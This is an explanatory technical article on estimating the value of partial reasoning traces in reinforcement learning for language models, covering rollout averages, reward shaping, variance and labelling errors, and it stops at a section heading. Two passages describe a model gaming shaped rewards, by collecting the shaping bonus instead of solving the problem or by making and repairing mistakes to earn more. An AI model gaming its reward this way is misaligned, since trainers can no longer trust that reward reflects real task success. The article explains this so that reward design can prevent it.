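# Estimating the value of a partial reasoning trace: rollout success rates versus model-internal probabilities

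## What the value of an unfinished solution means

Large language models tackle hard questions by writing out a chain of reasoning steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. Developers improve this ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kind of solution more likely. The value of a partial trace is a number that describes how promising an unfinished solution is, and researchers estimate it in two main ways. They can let the model finish the solution many times and count the successes, or they can cut the reasoning off, append a short prompt for the answer, and read the probability that the model gives to the correct one. The two estimates often differ because the first measures how often the model succeeds when it continues reasoning, while the second measures how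 likely it is to give the correct answer immediately.

Trainers want such a number because the usual reward is sparse. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and tokens (word fragments) before the end get no reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which actions deserve credit for a result, to this sparsity. If a sixty-step trace ends in a wrong answer, the 0 doesn't show whether step 3 or step 58 caused the error. Some widely used training methods give every token in the response the same credit, which is probably wasteful. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each step changed the chance of success on a set of competition maths problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at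 all. In one of its example traces, a single step contains the key insight, and the model always finishes correctly from there.

### Value, Q and advantage

A small problem is enough to fix the terms. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6? Suppose a model writes this:

1. There are 25 multiples of 4.
2. There are 16 multiples of 6.
3. Numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them.
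4. 25 + 16 − 8 = 33, so the answer is 33.

It is easy to make a mistake at step 3. A model that multiplies 4 by 6 will count the 4 multiples of 24 and end with 37, and one that doesn't subtract the overlap will end with 41.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, set out the standard vocabulary. A policy is a model together with its way of sampling text, seen as a rule for choosing the next reasoning step. The policy in training is the base policy, $\pi$. A prefix $s$ is the question plus the steps written so far, and a step $a$ extends it to a longer prefix $s'$. Nothing random happens between $s$ and $s'$ apart from the model's own choice of words, which makes text simpler than most settings for reinforcement learning. The value of a prefix is then

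$$V^{\pi}(s) = \Pr(\text{the final answer is correct} \mid \pi \text{ continues from } s).$$

In reinforcement learning, "value" usually means expected future reward. When the reward is either 1 or 0, that expectation equals the probability of receiving a 1, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) states.

The action value, or Q, belongs to a step. It is the chance of success once $\pi$ has taken that step, so $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = V^{\pi}(s')$. The value of the prefix is the average of Q over all the steps that $\pi$ might write next, each weighted by its probability:

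$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The advantage of a step, which Setlur and colleagues also call progress, is the change in value that the step causes:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s).$$

For example, suppose $\pi$ solves the problem 46% of the time from the bare question, 48% after step 1 and 50% after step 2. It then writes the correct step 3 50% of the time, which raises the value to 0.90. It counts multiples of 24 instead 30% of the time, and the other 20% of the time it adds 25 and 16 and ignores the overlap. Either mistake lowers the value to 0.10, which is above zero because $\pi$ occasionally repairs the error later. The average is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50, which equals the value after step 2. The correct step 3 has an advantage of +0.40 and each mistake has an advantage of −0.40, while steps 1 and 2 each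 have an advantage of +0.02.

Q and advantage can rank steps differently. Beam search extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring few. Setlur and colleagues describe a case where one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 but starts from a poor one. A search that ranks by Q keeps the harmful step and discards the prefix from which the model was making progress. Q depends on both how promising the prefix was and how much the step helped, whereas the advantage subtracts the prefix's value to measure only the step's effect.

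Neither quantity measures whether a step is correct. The arithmetic in Step 1 is correct, but its advantage is close to zero because $\pi$ would almost always have got it right anyway. Setlur and colleagues argue that a reward for steps should track eventual success rather than mathematical correctness, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to discovering an answer. However, this means that an incorrect step that reliably leads to the right final answer also earns a positive advantage.

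### Success depends on who continues

The superscript in $V^{\pi}$ shows that the value of an unfinished solution depends on the model that continues it as well as on the text. A strong model might almost always reach the correct answer from a partial solution that a weak model would almost never complete correctly. A trainer can choose any of three targets.

The most direct target is $V^{\pi}(s)$, the chance of success if the base policy continues reasoning from the prefix $s$. A trainer can instead estimate $V^{\mu}(s)$, the chance of success if another policy $\mu$ continues from $s$. Setlur and colleagues call $\mu$ the prover policy and prefer to measure progress with it, for reasons that depend on which steps its success rate can distinguish. A third target is the chance of success under forced termination, when the model must answer immediately. The trace stops at $s$, an answer prompt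 follows, and the trainer either samples an answer and checks it or reads the answer-now probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer at that point.

Strictly speaking, forced termination hands the unfinished solution over to another policy. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by ending the model's private reasoning early and making it give its best answer. The paper calls the resulting policy $\mu$ and notes in a footnote that $\mu$ and $\pi$ are distinct policies, even though they share one underlying model, because they produce different distributions of text. Answering now still deserves its own name, because the model keeps all its ability and loses only the chance to go on working.

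Here is how the three might look on the divisibility problem, again with invented figures and with a strong model as $\mu$.

| Prefix | $\pi$ continues | $\mu$ continues | Must answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| After step 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| After step 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| After step 3 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

After step 2, the model has a 50% chance of finishing correctly if it continues and a 15% chance of giving 33 if it must answer immediately. Both figures can be exactly right, because the first includes the effect of work that the model has not yet done but probably will do if allowed to continue. The gain from step 3 also differs across the columns: 0.40 if $\pi$ continues, 0.02 if the strong model does, and 0.60 if the model must answer immediately. A claim that a step helped is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the policy.

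### Paying for changes in value

A trainer with a number for each prefix can reward each step by the change in that number. Any number used this way is called a potential, written $\Phi$. It may be a value, an answer-now probability or a cruder measure. The model may learn to collect this extra reward instead of reaching the correct answer.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews their theorem. If the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ has the form

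$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

then the policies that are optimal with the extra reward are exactly those that were optimal without it. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number that shrinks later rewards. Work on language-model reasoning often sets it to 1, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do. The converse holds as well: a trainer who assumes nothing further about the environment has no other form of step-by-step bonus with this guarantee, apart from rescaling the reward.

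The proof is a cancellation. Each intermediate potential occurs twice in the sum over a trace, with a plus sign for the step that arrives at the prefix and a minus sign for the step that leaves it. With $\gamma = 1$ only the two ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ can favour one solution over another, but the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot, because it is the same for every solution to a given question. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two possible end states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a true reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, and starting from a state with zero potential, a learner receives 110 for reaching the first and 1,000 for reaching the second, so it learns to prefer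 the wrong one. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a trace stops. This condition applies to all reasoning traces, since they always stop.

In the divisibility problem, we use $V^{\pi}$ as the potential and set it to zero at the end. We compare the correct trace with one that counts multiples of 24 at step 3 and ends with 37.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
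| Correct trace, shaping only | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.40 | −0.90 | −0.46 |
| Wrong trace, shaping only | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.46 |
| Correct trace, with outcome reward | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.54 |
| Wrong trace, with outcome reward | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.46 |

Shaping alone gives both traces a total reward of −0.46, which is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The last step of the correct solution gets −0.90 from shaping and 1 from the outcome reward, for a net of +0.10. With both rewards, each step receives exactly its advantage, so credit is spread across the steps that contributed to the outcome instead of all arriving at the end. The correct trace's total is still exactly 1 higher than the wrong one's.

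Language-model training rarely meets the conditions in full. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) takes its potential from a trained model that scores reasoning, and uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares whole responses to the same question. When the rewards are summed over a whole response, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the score of the finished response. This saves computation but removes the step-level signal. The remaining term is the one Grześ warns about, so any claim that the best policy stays the same needs a further argument. *TACO* (2026), a method for models that call tools, uses the correctness of a probe answer taken partway through as its potential. The paper presents the theorem as a soundness argument and not as a guarantee, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and partly because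 the probe only approximates the value. The rescaling is the more serious problem for the theorem, which does not require $\Phi$ to be accurate, although an inaccurate $\Phi$ is less useful.

*SHAPE* (2026) deliberately departs from the theorem. Strict invariance would also preserve any tendency to ramble, since the outcome reward does not depend on length. The method makes the discount depend on the length of each step, which amounts to a penalty proportional to the current potential. The penalty is small early on, when the model is far from the answer, and larger when it is nearly there. The paper instead proves a weaker property, that correct solutions of any length still receive more reward than incorrect ones.

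A more tempting alternative to using true differences is to reward rises in value and ignore falls. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on a simulated agent crossing a small grid to reach a goal. The agent could earn about as much by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells as by reaching the goal, and no agent learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus. A reasoning trace cannot return to an earlier prefix, because the text only grows, but its value can still go up and down. A trace whose value runs 0.50, 0.10, 0.50, 0.10, 0.50 earns a total of zero from true differences but 0.80 if only the rises count, so a model could in principle gain reward by making mistakes and repairing them.

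A potential can satisfy every condition and still not speed up learning. In the same experiments, a potential based on the shortest walkable path made agents learn faster on a grid with lava, while one based on straight-line distance gave no detectable gain over no shaping. Both leave the optimal policy unchanged, apart from a small effect of the time limit. A trainer can therefore use the theorem to establish that a per-prefix number is safe to use, but needs experiments to find out whether it is worth computing.

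### Why true value has no upward trend

It is natural to expect value to climb as a solution proceeds. On average, under $\pi$'s own sampling, it does not. The value of a prefix is already the average over everything that $\pi$ might write next, so the expected value after the next step equals the value now:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right] = V^{\pi}(s).$$

A sequence with this property is a martingale. This means the expected advantage of a step sampled from $\pi$ is zero, which *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves. In the example, half the continuations after step 2 raise the value by 0.40 and half lower it by 0.40.

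Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *BRIAR* that the expected squared advantages add up to exactly $V^{\pi}(s_0)\,(1 - V^{\pi}(s_0))$, which is never more than 1/4. This follows because the value sequence starts at $V^{\pi}(s_0)$, ends at the outcome, 1 or 0, and has uncorrelated steps. In the example, the value after step 2 is 0.5, so the remaining steps should contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Step 3 contributes 0.40² = 0.16. Step 4 contributes the other 0.09, since a prefix worth 0.90 ends at 1 nine times in ten and at 0 otherwise, and a prefix worth 0.10 does the reverse.

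Spread evenly over fifty steps, a total variance of 0.25 allows a typical change in value of only about 0.07 per step. If a few decisive steps account for most of the variance, as the traces of Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest, the other steps change the value too little to detect easily. When $\pi$ nearly always or nearly never solves a problem, the total variance is close to zero.

The martingale property is easy to miss because people tend to look at solutions that worked. Value has to rise among traces that end correctly, because it finishes at 1. In the example, the average value after step 3 is 0.50 overall, but 0.82 among traces that go on to succeed and 0.18 among those that fail. A rising curve on correct traces shows that a measure carries information about the outcome, but not that reasoning raises the measure in general.

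The same caution applies to a well-known argument about answer-now probabilities. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rewards steps that raise the log-probability of the correct answer, and proves that a step does not lower it on average. But the steps in the proof come from an idealised policy that has been told the answer, not from $\pi$. The proof also uses Bayes' rule, which treats the model's probabilities for steps and for answers as parts of one consistent distribution. Under that assumption, steps sampled from $\pi$ would leave the expected answer-now probability unchanged. Real models need not be consistent in this way when a prompt interrupts their reasoning, so their answer-now probability can drift upwards on average as the reasoning proceeds, whereas $V^{\pi}$ cannot.

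### Bias, variance and the answer key

Trainers see only estimates of true values. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Its variance measures how widely individual estimates spread around that average.

Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that averaging the outcomes of completions sampled from $\pi$ gives an unbiased estimate of $V^{\pi}$ with any number of samples. More samples reduce the variance but take more computation. They compare this with a value network, a separate model trained to predict value from the text. In their tests, its predictions were biased, and it barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. More data reduces variance but doesn't remove bias. In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of this difference in robot training, where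 they discard part of the feedback from failed attempts. Averaging over more batches shrinks the reduction in variance they get from discarding feedback, while any bias they introduce stays the same size.

Bias also depends on what is being estimated. After step 2 of the divisibility problem, the answer-now probability is 0.15. This correctly measures the model's readiness to answer at that moment, but as an estimate of $V^{\pi}$ it is 0.35 too low. Repeated readings at the same prefix give the same number, so they have no sampling variance and cannot reduce this error.

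Both methods need a reference answer. Setlur and colleagues check each completion's final answer against it, while Yoon and colleagues score the tokens of the reference answer itself. Reference answers are available for training problems but not for new ones, so Setlur and colleagues train another model to predict the advantage of a step from the text alone.

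## Counting how often sampled completions succeed

The most direct way to estimate $V^{\pi}(s)$ is to let $\pi$ finish the solution several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Each of these completions is a rollout. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the trace at the end of a reasoning step, which leaves a prefix $s$.
2. Feed $s$ back to the model and sample $K$ separate completions, each running to a final answer.
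3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer, and score the completion 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. Average the $K$ scores.

If $R_k$ is the score of completion $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_K(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

Estimating the success rate at every step boundary gives a value for each prefix, and the change in value from one prefix to the next gives the advantage of the step between them. Kazemnejad and colleagues use nine rollouts per prefix by default and assign a step's advantage to every token in it. They could divide the trace into smaller steps, but each additional boundary needs its own set of rollouts.

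The method requires restarting from an intermediate state. Schulman and colleagues used it in 2015 in the "vine" variant of a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, but few environments allow such restarts. A language model can restart from any point in a trace because the prefix is only text. Two methods from 2024, Math-Shepherd by Peiyi Wang and colleagues and OmegaPRM by Liangchen Luo and colleagues, established rollouts as a way to label reasoning steps without human annotators.

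Trainers turn the $K$ scores into a label in one of two ways, both defined in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The soft label is the fraction of completions that are correct, which is $\hat V_K(s)$. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 otherwise.

Only the soft label estimates value. For a prefix with true value $p$, the hard label equals 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which approaches 1 as $K$ grows unless $p$ is exactly zero, so the hard label tests whether the model can still recover. In the divisibility problem, a trace that counts multiples of 24 at step 3 has a value of 0.10. It gets a hard label of 1 57% of the time with 8 rollouts and almost always with 64. Prefixes with values of 0.50 and 0.90 both get a hard label of 1 nearly every time, so comparing their labels gives almost no information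 about the step between them.

### How noisy the estimate is

Each rollout is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $V^{\pi}(s)$. The average of $K$ flips is therefore unbiased, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat V_K(s)\right] = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}, \qquad p = V^{\pi}(s).$$

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that no unbiased estimator using only these $K$ outcomes has lower variance. A trainer who wants less noise has to sample more, use other information or accept some bias.

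The estimate is unbiased only for the policy that generates the rollouts, and that policy includes the sampling settings. If training uses one temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and the rollouts use another, the average estimates the success rate of a slightly different policy. Similarly, if completions that hit a length limit count as failures, the average estimates the chance of success within that limit.

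A step's advantage subtracts one noisy average from another, so the two variances add. With $p$ before the step and $p'$ after it,

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat V_K(s') - \hat V_K(s)\right] = \frac{p(1-p) + p'(1-p')}{K}.$$

Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55, and a trainer samples 8 rollouts from the prefix before the step and 8 from the prefix after it. The variance of the estimated gain is (0.2500 + 0.2475)/8 ≈ 0.062, so its standard error is about 0.25, five times the true gain. The estimated gain is positive in 48% of cases, negative in 33%, and zero in the other 19%.

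For the gain to equal two standard errors, the standard error must fall to 0.025. This requires 0.4975/0.025² ≈ 800 rollouts per prefix, or roughly 40,000 completions for a fifty-step trace.

Large changes take far fewer rollouts to detect. The correct step 3 in the divisibility problem raises the value from 0.50 to 0.90. With 8 rollouts per prefix, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, so this gain of 0.40 is close to two standard errors. Detecting the gain of 0.02 at step 2 would take thousands of rollouts.

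Neighbouring advantages also share an estimate, so an error in it shifts them in opposite directions. Suppose three successive prefixes all have a true value of 0.50, but the middle one happens to get 6 successes out of 8 while the others get 4. The first step then appears to gain 0.25 and the second to lose 0.25. A reader would see an insight followed by a blunder, although neither step changed the true value.

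This noise is less of a problem for training than for inspecting a single trace. An update combines the advantages of thousands of steps, so independent errors partly cancel. Kazemnejad and colleagues show that their rollout estimates leave the expected direction of the update unbiased for any $K \geq 1$, and small values of $K$ worked reasonably well in their training runs. Eight rollouts per prefix can therefore be enough to improve a model even when they are far too few to show whether a particular step helped.

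### Longer traces leave less to detect

The gain of 0.05 in the example is not unusually small for a long trace. The identity from Yang and colleagues explains why. If $A_t$ is the advantage of step $t$ in a trace of $T$ steps, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left[A_t^2\right] = V^{\pi}(s_0)\left(1-V^{\pi}(s_0)\right) \le \tfrac14.$$

The total does not depend on the number of steps, so the average per step falls as the number of steps grows. With $T$ steps, the root-mean-square advantage is at most $1/(2\sqrt{T})$, which is 0.16 for ten steps and 0.035 for two hundred.

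The right-hand side is also the variance of a single rollout from $s_0$. If every step contributes equally to the sum, the rollout variances of all $T$ advantage estimates add up to $V^{\pi}(s_0)(1-V^{\pi}(s_0)) \times T/K$, which is $T/K$ times the total signal. With 50 steps and 8 rollouts per prefix, the noise variance is about six times the signal. The trainer needs 50 rollouts per prefix to make them equal.

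Equal contributions are an unfavourable case. If a single step settles the outcome, every prefix after it has a value of 0 or 1, and all its rollouts have the same outcome. The expected squared advantage of that step is then $K$ times the variance of its estimate, so 8 rollouts are usually enough. Real traces seem to lie between these cases. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the value, which suggests that many traces are closer to the single-step case.

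Noisy estimates for each segment also need to be more accurate than one number shared across the whole response. *FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate estimates have a lower mean squared error than any shared number once $K$ passes a threshold, which depends on how much the true advantages differ between segments. If the cut points are chosen in advance, the identity above determines that difference. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the threshold is about 11 rollouts for a response in four segments and about 102 for one in fifty. These thresholds come from a worst-case bound, so fewer rollouts may be enough. Still, they are a reason to use a few long segments when rollouts are scarce, and Jia and colleagues use four segments with 8 rollouts each.

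### Measured accuracy

Jia and colleagues measured how quickly rollout estimates settle. They used a diffusion language model, a type that fills in masked text, and made it write from left to right on problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. For each prefix they sampled 32 rollouts as a reference, then drew smaller subsets 20 times and compared the results.

| Rollouts per prefix | Same sign of change as the reference | Average error in value |
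|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.4% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 92.3% | 0.07 |
| 16 | 94.8% | 0.06 |

There are several reasons to discount these figures, which look much better than the example of 0.50 and 0.55. The subsets come from the same 32 rollouts as the reference, so a 16-rollout estimate shares half the reference's data. The reference is noisy too. Signs also agree when both changes are zero, which happens often if the model always succeeds from both prefixes. Many prefixes probably have values close to 1, because these models answer about 90% of GSM8K test questions correctly after training.

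The size of the errors supports this reading. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1 here, so values run from −1 to 1, and an error of 0.07 in value is an error of only 0.035 in success rate. With 8 independent rollouts, the estimated success rate of a prefix that succeeds half the time is off by about 0.14 on average, so most prefixes in the test must have had success rates much closer to 0 or 1.

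The error in the table also falls less regularly than sampling theory predicts. Doubling the number of independent rollouts should cut it by about 30%, or somewhat more when the subsets overlap with the reference. The measured error falls by 24%, then 68%, then 14%. This makes the apparent best tradeoff at 8 rollouts hard to trust, and the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to harder problems.

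Kazemnejad and colleagues compared rollout estimates with a value network's predictions on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They used a stronger reference of 256 rollouts per prefix, which has a standard error of at most 0.03, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that reference. The rollouts were correct 70–90% of the time throughout training, while the value network started low and gradually improved to 65%.

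The 70–90% figure depends on the problems as much as on the method. Nine rollouts can only produce estimates that are multiples of 1/9, which are 0.11 apart. If a prefix's true value is 0.50, the closest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, both more than 0.05 away, so its estimate is never correct. If the true value is 1/3, the estimate is correct only when exactly three rollouts succeed, which happens about 27% of the time. Scores as high as 70–90% are possible only if most prefixes had values near 0 or 1. Nine rollouts are least accurate for prefixes with intermediate values, where the advantages are largest.

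Comparing alternative next steps is more informative. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from a shared prefix and checked whether each method gave its highest score to the step with the highest reference value. Random guessing would be right one time in five. The value network's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training, while the rollouts' accuracy was high throughout.

The network's error grows as the trace proceeds, while the rollout error falls. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memory, whereas later steps are more varied. They attribute the fall in rollout error to the model becoming more predictable as it conditions on a longer context.

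The martingale identity leads to the same expectation for rollouts. After $t$ steps, the average variance of a single rollout is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_t(1-V_t)\right] = V_0(1-V_0) - \sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}\left[A_i^2\right],$$

where $V_t$ is the value after $t$ steps. Each step that changes the value uses up some of the remaining uncertainty, so later rollouts agree with one another more often. The same number of rollouts therefore gives a more accurate estimate near the end of a trace than near the beginning.

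The value network in these experiments failed at this task despite an explained variance of 0.7–0.9, which is normally a good result. A likely reason is that problems differ greatly in difficulty, so a network can predict outcomes well by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, without capturing how an individual step changes the chance of success.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They estimated values with rollouts at fixed points along each response and checked whether a value network predicted if the estimate would rise or fall between points. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the false claim that an equation has only one solution lowered the rollout estimate by 0.992, while the network predicted a rise of 0.036.

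Noise in the rollouts could explain some of this, because the sign of a random error is unpredictable. But in a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested only changes larger than their estimated noise, and a standard network still scored just 51%. A redesigned network, which adds up small contributions from each token, reached 54%. Noisy rollouts are clearly the better of the two for judging individual steps.

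### Getting more from the same rollouts

The plain average is already the best unbiased estimate from $K$ outcomes of one prefix, so improving on it requires outcomes from other prefixes or an assumption about how values behave.

**Sharing rollouts in a tree.** A completion that starts after step 3 is also part of a completion that starts after step 2. A trainer can sample several next steps from a prefix, sample completions from each, and use each completion's outcome for every prefix it extends. The samples form a tree, and the value of a branching point is the average of the values of its branches.

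The shared outcomes are less informative than independent ones because they have steps in common. In the divisibility problem, the value after step 2 is 0.50, so an estimate from eight independent rollouts has a variance of 0.25/8 ≈ 0.031. If the trainer instead samples two versions of step 3 and four completions from each, the variance rises to 0.091. Sampling only two versions contributes 0.16/2 = 0.08 of this, and the completions contribute 0.09/8 ≈ 0.011. These eight outcomes therefore estimate the value after step 2 less precisely than three independent rollouts would, but they also give the trainer an estimate for each version of step 3 without further sampling.

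The averages are unbiased only if $\pi$ itself samples the branches and the trainer weights them properly. Suppose one branch succeeds 4 times out of 4 and another 2 times out of 4, for an average of 0.75. The trainer then runs 12 more rollouts from the second branch, whose outcomes were mixed, and 6 succeed. Pooling all 20 outcomes gives 0.60, because the second branch now counts four times as much as the first. Averaging the two branches' success rates still gives 0.75.

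Yang and colleagues' method, BRIAR, mostly expands prefixes whose outcome is still uncertain, because settled prefixes have almost no advantage left to find. It first samples six completions of the question and abandons it if all six succeed or all six fail. This saves computation but also discards some useful questions. A question that the model solves 90% of the time has a 53% chance of being abandoned.

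**Smoothing across neighbouring prefixes.** Most steps change the value only slightly, so a large estimated change is often mostly noise. BRIAR treats the value of each prefix as the value of the one before it plus a random change with an average of zero. It then combines the evidence in two passes. The upward pass carries outcomes from the ends of the tree to the question, giving less weight to distant evidence. The downward pass pulls each estimate towards that of its parent. For a parent $u$ and a child $c$, the resulting advantage is

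$$\hat A_{u\to c} = G\,(\hat\mu_c - \hat V_u),$$

where $\hat\mu_c$ is the estimate from the child's own completions, $\hat V_u$ is the smoothed value of the parent, and $G$ is a number between 0 and 1. $G$ is close to 1 when the child has many completions and the parent is undecided. It is smaller when the child has few completions or the parent already looks settled.

The martingale property guarantees that changes average to zero when $\pi$ samples the steps, but BRIAR's assumption about their size is less reliable. BRIAR allows smaller changes for values near 0 and 1, which is correct for true values, but it estimates those values from only a few rollouts. A prefix with a true value of 0.70 produces six successes in a row 12% of the time. BRIAR then treats the prefix as nearly settled and allows less than a third of the variance it would allow an undecided one, so it underestimates the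 effect of a real mistake at the next step.

In practice, smoothing made the estimates more accurate. Yang and colleagues built 128 trees on competition problems and compared the estimates with a reference of 256 rollouts per prefix. Among steps whose reference advantage was at least 0.05 in absolute value, simple averages over the branches gave the wrong sign 24.8% of the time. A smoother that allowed equally large changes everywhere reduced this to 15.2%, and BRIAR's version reduced it to 8.9%. The mean squared error of the values fell from 0.0241 to 0.0138. The error rates are approximate because the reference is also noisy. The difference between two 256-rollout averages can have a standard error of 0.044, so the reference itself may have the wrong sign for steps close to the 0.05 cut-off.

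Jia and colleagues use a simpler kind of shrinkage that treats each estimated change $d$ separately, multiplying it by $d^2/(d^2+u)$, where $u$ is an upper bound on the error variance of $d$. With 8 rollouts per prefix and outcomes of 0 or 1, $u$ is 0.0625 for every segment except the last. An estimated change of 0.40 shrinks to 0.29, and one of 0.05 shrinks to 0.002. The method assumes nothing about neighbouring steps, but it removes most small signals, whether they are true or false.

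**Mixing in the next prefix.** The low-cost estimator of Sun and colleagues uses rollouts that the trainer has already collected at the following prefix. Because the expected value after the next step equals the value now, the estimate at $s'$ is also an unbiased estimate of $V^{\pi}(s)$, provided that one averages over all the steps $\pi$ might take. The method therefore combines the two:

$$\hat V_{\text{mix}}(s) = c\,\hat V_K(s) + (1-c)\,\hat V_K(s').$$

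The best weight $c$ depends on how much the next step can change the value. If the next step never changes the value, both averages estimate the same number, and an equal mix halves the variance. After step 2 of the divisibility problem, the next step can change the value a lot, so the estimate at $s'$ has a variance of 0.171 as an estimate of the current value, compared with 0.031 for the direct estimate. The best mix puts about 85% of the weight on the direct estimate and lowers the variance by 15%, equivalent to using 9 or 10 rollouts instead of 8. Sun and colleagues found a similar gain in simulation, where 8 rollouts with the mix were about as accurate as 10 without it.

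A trainer has to estimate the best weight. The method trains a model to predict the distribution of the next value, assumes that this distribution is bell-shaped, and tries a fixed set of weights. If none appears to lower the variance, it keeps the plain average. Sun and colleagues support the bell-shape assumption with plots from five randomly chosen questions, after leaving out short solutions and questions whose first step had a value of 0 or 1. The assumption would fail at a decisive step, such as the one in the divisibility problem, where the next value is either 0.90 or 0.10.

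The mix also does little to help measure a single step. It raises the expected estimate after step 2 from 0.50 to about 0.56 on a trace that gets step 3 right, and lowers it to about 0.44 on one that gets step 3 wrong. These errors cancel only across many traces. If the trainer subtracts the mixed estimate from the plain estimate at $s'$, the result is exactly $c$ times the ordinary difference, so the signal and the noise shrink by the same factor.

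The method is better suited to its purpose of labelling data for a verifier, a model that learns from many traces to predict value. In one test, verifiers chose the best of 32 solutions to each competition problem. The mix raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8% for a verifier built on one base model, but left it at 29.0% for a verifier built on a stronger base model.

### When a wrong step gets a high score

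The errors described so far are all in estimating value, and more rollouts or better statistics reduce them. Rollout scores also mislead when someone treats them as a measure of whether a step is correct. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes can reach the right answer from a prefix that contains a false statement. The prefix then has a high value, so even an accurate estimate gives the false step a high score.

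Xie and colleagues call this a false positive. A false negative is a correct step that gets a low score because the model fails later on. In both cases the label depends on what the model does after the step, which has no bearing on whether the step is correct. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) draw the same distinction in *ReST-RL*. They train a model to predict the value of a partial solution, meaning its expected final reward, and state that this does not judge the latest line. They point out that Math-Shepherd's soft label is also a value, although Math-Shepherd treats it as a measure of whether the step is correct.

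In one example from Xie and colleagues, the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly finds the factors 3, 7 and 481, but then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A scoring model trained on rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The step's true value could still be high, because a model might recheck its factors and recover. But the scoring model also gave 58.9 to the last line, which states the wrong answer, 484. The true value there is zero because the solution is finished. Self-correction cannot explain that score, so part of the problem in this example is that the scoring model predicts value badly.

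Xie and colleagues measured the mismatch more generally by comparing hard labels, based on rollouts from seven models, with human judgements of individual steps. The two agreed only 61–67% of the time, and larger models did not do better. Hard labels are especially vulnerable because a single completion that repairs the error is enough to mark a false step as correct, and sampling more completions makes such a repair more likely.

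To address this, they have a second language model read each successful completion. If a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This raised all seven models' agreement with the human judgements, to between 67% and 71%. Self-correction therefore causes some of the disagreement but is not the main source, since around 30% of the labels still differ from the human judgements.

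The correction also changes what the label measures, which is now the chance that the model succeeds without revising the step. In the divisibility problem, the trace that counts multiples of 24 has a value of 0.10, all of it from completions that repair the mistake. The filter lowers its soft label to zero. That is the right label for a false step, but it understates the trace's value by 0.10. The gap grows as the model gets better at checking its work. If it caught this mistake nine times out of ten, the true value would be 0.90 and the corrected label would still be zero.

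## Reading the probability of the correct answer in one pass

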